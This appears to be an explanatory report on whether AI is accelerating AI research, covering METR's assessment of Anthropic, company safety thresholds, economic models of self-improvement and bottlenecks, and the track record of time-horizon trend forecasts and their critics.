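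In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would speed up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They tentatively calculate that each one-point rise in the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would have to rise about fourfold, but at 9% per point it would rise only 2.4-fold.

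This estimate dates from September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also point out that AI could rapidly get better at AI research without improving as fast at other valuable work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their access included benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, and METR called it unprecedented,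 as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of that period came after the 2024 speed-up in the ECI, so the 2024 speed-up doesn't explain the new one.

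The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, the lowest of which is hardly an acceleration. Including models from every developer gave a ratio of 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

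The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding the most recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with otherwise unchanged growth, though he notes that the released models alone could support that explanation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

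Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence therefore supports an acceleration in benchmark scores, but accepting that AI caused most of it requires trusting METR's judgement.

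### Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's research tasks

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from automated research rather than from compute or other inputs.

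In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a large but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

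At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. Since the policy counts expected progress, the announcement doesn't confirm that Anthropic had measured a doubling.

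OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

If AI did 46% of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, so the last few tasks that people still do strongly affect the pace. But OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that staff chose to hand over, so it can't be used as the share of all its research that AI does.

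OpenAI's use of AI grew much faster than its agents' success rate. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. A chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows daily use rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. If spending on agents counts as research effort, R can now grow several-fold within months, which hiring could never achieve. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much research the extra spending produced.

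### Extrapolating the acceleration

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Training compute also contributes to progress and hasn't accelerated, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. The figures used earlier give a similar result. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, algorithms account for 59% of progress and would have to improve 1 + 1/0.59, or 2.7, times as fast.

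Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times faster then requires four to nine times the labour. After several months at the faster pace, the easier improvements have already been made, so she raises her estimate of the labour required to about tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

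Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to her figure but only weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Kwa (2026) derives a more cautious figure from code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's effective output. Other METR staff disagree with him.

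Cotra's main warning is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, at twice the old pace, progress that used to take a year takes six months. If each such step doubled the pace again, the next steps would take three months, six weeks and so on, and the infinite series of steps would take 12 months in total.

If each step raised the pace by only 20%, the series would take 36 months. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, five years of progress at the old rate would take two and a half years. An estimate that progress is now twice as fast is compatible with all three cases, because it measures only the current speed, not how strongly one gain leads to the next. Cotra, who works at METR, had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material.

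The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

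| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research judgement continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in labour continue exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of each task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Rising research gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

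These methods agree fairly well, but most use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so an error in either would affect several dates at once. The dates also moved quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their forecasts had changed little and that they felt somewhat more confident. At the time, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

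The February 2027 date comes from the few simulated futures in which that unlikely event happened, and these have unusual settings. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. They looked into why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. Their case for 2027 doesn't depend entirely on that model, since extending recent progress in a straight line also gives 2027, but the model's errors make its exact dates doubtful. Nine months earlier, a simpler model listed in METR's *Notes* had put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032.

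### What could limit the acceleration

Compute may be harder to replace than Cotra's calculation assumes. Suppose that labour and compute for experiments contribute equally at first, and AI then multiplies labour by ten while compute stays the same. If labour can fully replace compute, research output rises 5.5-fold. Under Cotra's square-root rule, it rises 3.2-fold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, output doesn't rise at all.

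Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their economic model gave divergent results, so the data don't settle the question. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, labour must be able to replace compute to some extent. But METR's finding about training compute doesn't show how much compute went to experiments, and Anthropic's total compute was growing rapidly.

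Progress is also limited by how much of the work researchers can do in parallel. In the standard model, enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

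For example, a project might have three months of work that researchers can divide and one month of computation that has to run in order. Ten times as many researchers would cut the total from four months to 1.3, but no number of researchers could cut it below one month. Faster chips or better methods might shorten that month, but extra AI researchers can't shorten it just by working in parallel.

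Trammell therefore adds a third quantity to λ and β, the rate at which technology raises the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If this limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology being improved, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

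AI systems that do research can coordinate more easily than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. But their similarity is also a weakness. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving growing teams of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

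Cunningham and colleagues point out that human judgement and high-quality data could also limit progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that many kinds of friction will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential, even as AI becomes central to development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls full self-improvement possible but "not inevitable".

These arguments are stronger against endless acceleration than against a further doubling of the pace. A ceiling on parallel work matters most when the number of AI researchers becomes enormous. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR ruled bottlenecks out.

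### The parallel with chip design

Sceptics reply that technologies have helped to improve themselves before. Engineers have used computers to design new chips for decades, and Moore's law neither sped up nor broke. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, records the similar view that AI in research is a "mundane extension" of existing software tools.

The history of chips shows that a trend can continue through a great deal of automation. Engineers once drew circuit layouts by hand, and software now arranges billions of transistors that nobody could place individually. Yet Bloom and colleagues found that research effort still rose 18-fold. Automation let engineers design larger chips, which created new problems that people had to solve. AI's past trends likewise include help from better software, so some assistance from AI doesn't by itself invalidate a forecast.

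The parallel weakens because doubling the number of transistors doesn't double the number of chip researchers. Chip density doubled about every two years, or 35% a year in logarithms, while research effort grew about 7% a year. In the standard model, these rates give a ratio λ/β of about 5, far above the threshold of 1, so progress should have accelerated sharply if research effort had risen in proportion to chip density. It didn't accelerate because, although computers did the calculations, people still chose the problems and factories still had to build and test new equipment.

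AI differs from chip design if it can also take over the new tasks that its own progress creates. METR found that AI couldn't yet contribute highly significant advances on its own, which suggests that people still set much of the pace at Anthropic in October 2026. That could change much faster than it did in chip design, judging by OpenAI's agents, whose success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. However, the agents still failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

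## Why do some forecasters trust the trend lines anyway?

Some forecasters extend the existing trend line without first working out how much AI will speed up its own development. Forecasts of industrial technologies set a precedent for this. Nagy and colleagues tested forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. The formulas used no engineering details, yet a typical ten-year forecast was off by a factor of only about 1.5.

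### Why a trend can hold without a known cause

Growth that depends on many influences can be steadier than any one of them. Suppose ten influences, such as chip design, budgets and training methods, contribute equally to yearly growth, and each varies independently by half its usual size from year to year. Total growth then varies by only 50%/√10, or about 16%. A forecaster who studies two of the ten and sees both weaken may predict a slowdown that the other eight largely prevent.

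Some influences also offset each other, as when larger budgets and better tools make up for ideas becoming harder to find. If these opposing influences grow together, the trend line stays nearly straight.

However, AI's inputs are only partly independent. Investors' money pays for chips, experiments, data and staff, so a fall in investment would weaken most of the ten influences at once. The argument supports extrapolating the trend through ordinary setbacks better than through a financial crisis.

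### Calendar time or investment?

In the AI Futures Project's model, progress can slow when investment does. Participants in an online discussion of the model debated whether to plot progress against money or time. One thought a straight line plotted against time would forecast better, at least until investment stopped or AI massively sped up research.

The participant's evidence came from chips. In the participant's view, a forecaster in 1990 who plotted chip progress against the semiconductor industry's yearly revenue and investment would have made bad predictions. Cumulative investment fitted notably better, and calendar years fitted slightly better still. Shifting the investment figures by three years, to allow for the time research takes, made no important difference.

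Another participant objected that if a massive change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should bend it. The reply was that much of the work has to happen in sequence, whatever the budget, and that the other forces roughly cancel unless one of them is very large. A third participant pointed out how hard it would have been to forecast progress in chips from the mechanisms behind it. In 1986, researchers demonstrated an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which now prints the smallest circuits, but few people in 1990 could have predicted how it would develop.

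This evidence is weak because it consists of informal plots, at least one made by Claude, and the fits stop at 2010. Until then, time and cumulative investment both rose smoothly, so a small difference in fit is little evidence about cause. Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart for the same reason. The participant who preferred calendar time expected cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, but thought this was only because companies slowed their investment growth when Moore's law began to fail.

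For AI, the choice of axis matters most if spending growth changes. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, slowing compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year lengthens the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to about 12. The horizon would then grow fourfold in two years, rather than almost elevenfold if the calendar trend continued. If calendar time were the driver, extra money or AI labour would speed up progress less than many forecasters expect. Equally good fits to past data can't show that calendar time is the driver, because AI spending has grown steadily over time.

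### The time-horizon trend as a forecast

Forecasters extend METR's graph of time horizons more often than any other trend line. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

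The table extends that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 56 minutes in February 2025.

| Model | Released | Seven-month line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.5 hours | At least 16 hours |
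| Best models | By November 2026 | 7.3 hours | About 40 hours |

Growth continued, as the line projected, but after 21 months the line was too low by a factor of more than five. Anyone who relied on it would have expected a 40-hour horizon in about April 2028, which was 17 months too late.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the trend, and the doubling time depended heavily on when the data began. Extending each version of the trend from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours gives three forecasts for November 2026.

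| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 33 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 82 hours |

The forecast based on data since 2023 was only about five weeks of progress behind the outcome. But a forecaster in January had no firm reason to prefer it to the other two, which differ from each other by a factor of more than four.

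METR also changed the tasks it used to measure the models. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks, rather than the 131 days found with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper without any change in the models. The November figure comes from another set of tasks, which adds longer and more open-ended ones. The changes in tasks could therefore explain part of the difference between forecast and outcome.

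Individual estimates also changed. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) records METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, which METR lowered to 12 hours after correcting its curve fitting. That difference is about a quarter of a doubling, too small to explain why the seven-month line fell so far behind.

Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's scale, but it can't explain the recent speed either, because the growth since Opus 4.5 has been well above 30 minutes.

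### Schrittwieser's predictions for 2026

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made one of the clearest public bets on the trend. In September 2025 he argued in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that people were dismissing AI progress as they had dismissed the early growth of Covid-19 cases. He extended METR's trend and the results of GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare AI's work with that of professionals from 44 occupations. He made three predictions:

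- models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026
- at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026
- models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027

For the eight-hour prediction to come true, the horizon had to double about every six months after GPT-5. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, so the prediction came true early if it refers to METR's 50% horizon. At 80% success, the horizon was still only about an hour and a half that spring. The horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone, and METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. So the prediction was right about the trend, but METR's data can't confirm its literal wording.

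Whether the prediction about experts came true depends on the test. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons, which meets the prediction on the measure Schrittwieser used. But Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which counts against a broader reading of the prediction. GDPval compares finished pieces of work, whereas an employee also has to work out what is needed and deal with other people. The prediction for 2027 has not been settled yet.

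### The paper that fitted a slowing curve

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton School, challenged the exponential trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's estimates for 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They fitted the S-shaped curve

h = γ·σ(δ1·d + δ2)

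where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the curve's steepness and position. Growth on such a curve is fastest at its midpoint, or inflection point, which their fit placed on 6 June 2025. The curve reaches half its ceiling there. Since the best models of that period had horizons of about 100 minutes, the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

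The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Those errors are in squared minutes, so the newest AI models dominate the comparison. A 10% miss on a horizon of 170 minutes gives a squared error of 289, while a 50% miss on a horizon of five minutes gives about six. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that their curves have more adjustable constants than METR's.

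They also proposed a mechanistic model, which multiplies an AI's base ability by a gain from reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. In this account, exponential growth continues only if a new breakthrough arrives before the gains from the last one run out.

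Later models soon passed these curves. In December, METR had published an estimated horizon of almost five hours for Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, although the error range began below two hours. Opus 4.6 came out a day after the paper's date, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's line and the two-part model were both too low, since they implied roughly five to seven hours by July.

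METR argues that such fits are generally unreliable because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues would accept much of this, since they wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are and considered continued exponential growth plausible. As they said, 15 data points couldn't settle the question, but they were wrong that the best models' growth had already passed its peak.

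### The burden of proof

Scott Alexander used the paper as his main example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He grants that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, but he objects to people who assume that the bend is about to come. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off sooner than they did, and official energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to stall. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* cites the same paper and calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness".

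Alexander argues that anyone who thinks AI will never reach some worrying level should either model the causes of progress or explain why ignorance favours an early end. For a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes, he proposes Lindy's law, under which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If today is a random moment in the life of a trend that has run for T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

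t/(T + t)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019. With T = 7 and t = 2, the formula gives his figure of 22%.

The formula's estimate depends on when the trend began. If it began with the speed-up in time horizons that Epoch AI dates to October 2024, the trend is just over two years old and has a 48% chance of changing again within two years. The formula doesn't show whether growth would then slow down or speed up. It gives reason to doubt both those who are sure of an imminent plateau and those who extend the current rate for a decade.

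### How other methods did

Trend lines are imperfect, but they look better when compared with alternatives such as expert surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Framing a question differently can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can check these dates yet, but such large revisions mean that at least one of the surveys was a poor guide.

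In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters missed badly, but this doesn't directly show that trend forecasters did better, because they had no comparable trend line for olympiad problems in 2022.

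Reasoning from first principles has erred in both directions. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reviewed arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that had seemed reasonably compelling. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and getting very large training runs to work, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, against about 210 historically, so progress was faster than the old trend but much slower than the arguments had suggested.

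The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* was also too steep at first. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader noted that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. The best estimate the following spring was still well below four hours.

Other arguments predicted a slowdown too soon. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. Through November 2026, the time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

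Combining the trend with judgement worked fairly well. Cotra's 24-hour forecast for the time horizon was somewhat low, and so was her January forecast of 169 for the best ECI score at the end of 2026, since the best score is already 174. Both errors were small compared with those of the reasoned forecasts for 2025.

### What the critics answer

Critics reply that people remember the trends that survived. Suppose researchers follow 64 measures, and each has an even chance of breaking in any year. After six years, one will probably still be intact by luck alone, and people will cite that one. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling of training compute was once as prominent as METR's graph is now, but forecasters no longer extend it. Even the participant who defended calendar time in the AI Futures discussion suspected that the time horizon might be more like clock speed, which stalled, than like the number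 of transistors on a chip.

METR's own forecasting record is short for the same reason. It chose its measure in 2025 and fitted the line to models released from 2019 to early 2025, so only the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026 test its forecast. The forecast failed that test because progress was faster than the original rate.

A trend line can also continue on its metric while actual work changes much less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam credits trend forecasters with some stunningly accurate predictions, but he calculates that a benchmark-based extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times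 the figure of about 12 minutes that he estimates from OpenAI's internal data.

Even after a longer run of successes, a trend might end without warning. Alexander's own article includes the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft.

The time-horizon record is also too short to measure that risk. A trend with a 5% chance of breaking each year would survive 20 months about 92% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would survive about 69% of the time. Survival so far is therefore only about a third more likely under the lower risk than under the higher one. Over ten years, the first trend would have a 60% chance of lasting and the second 11%.
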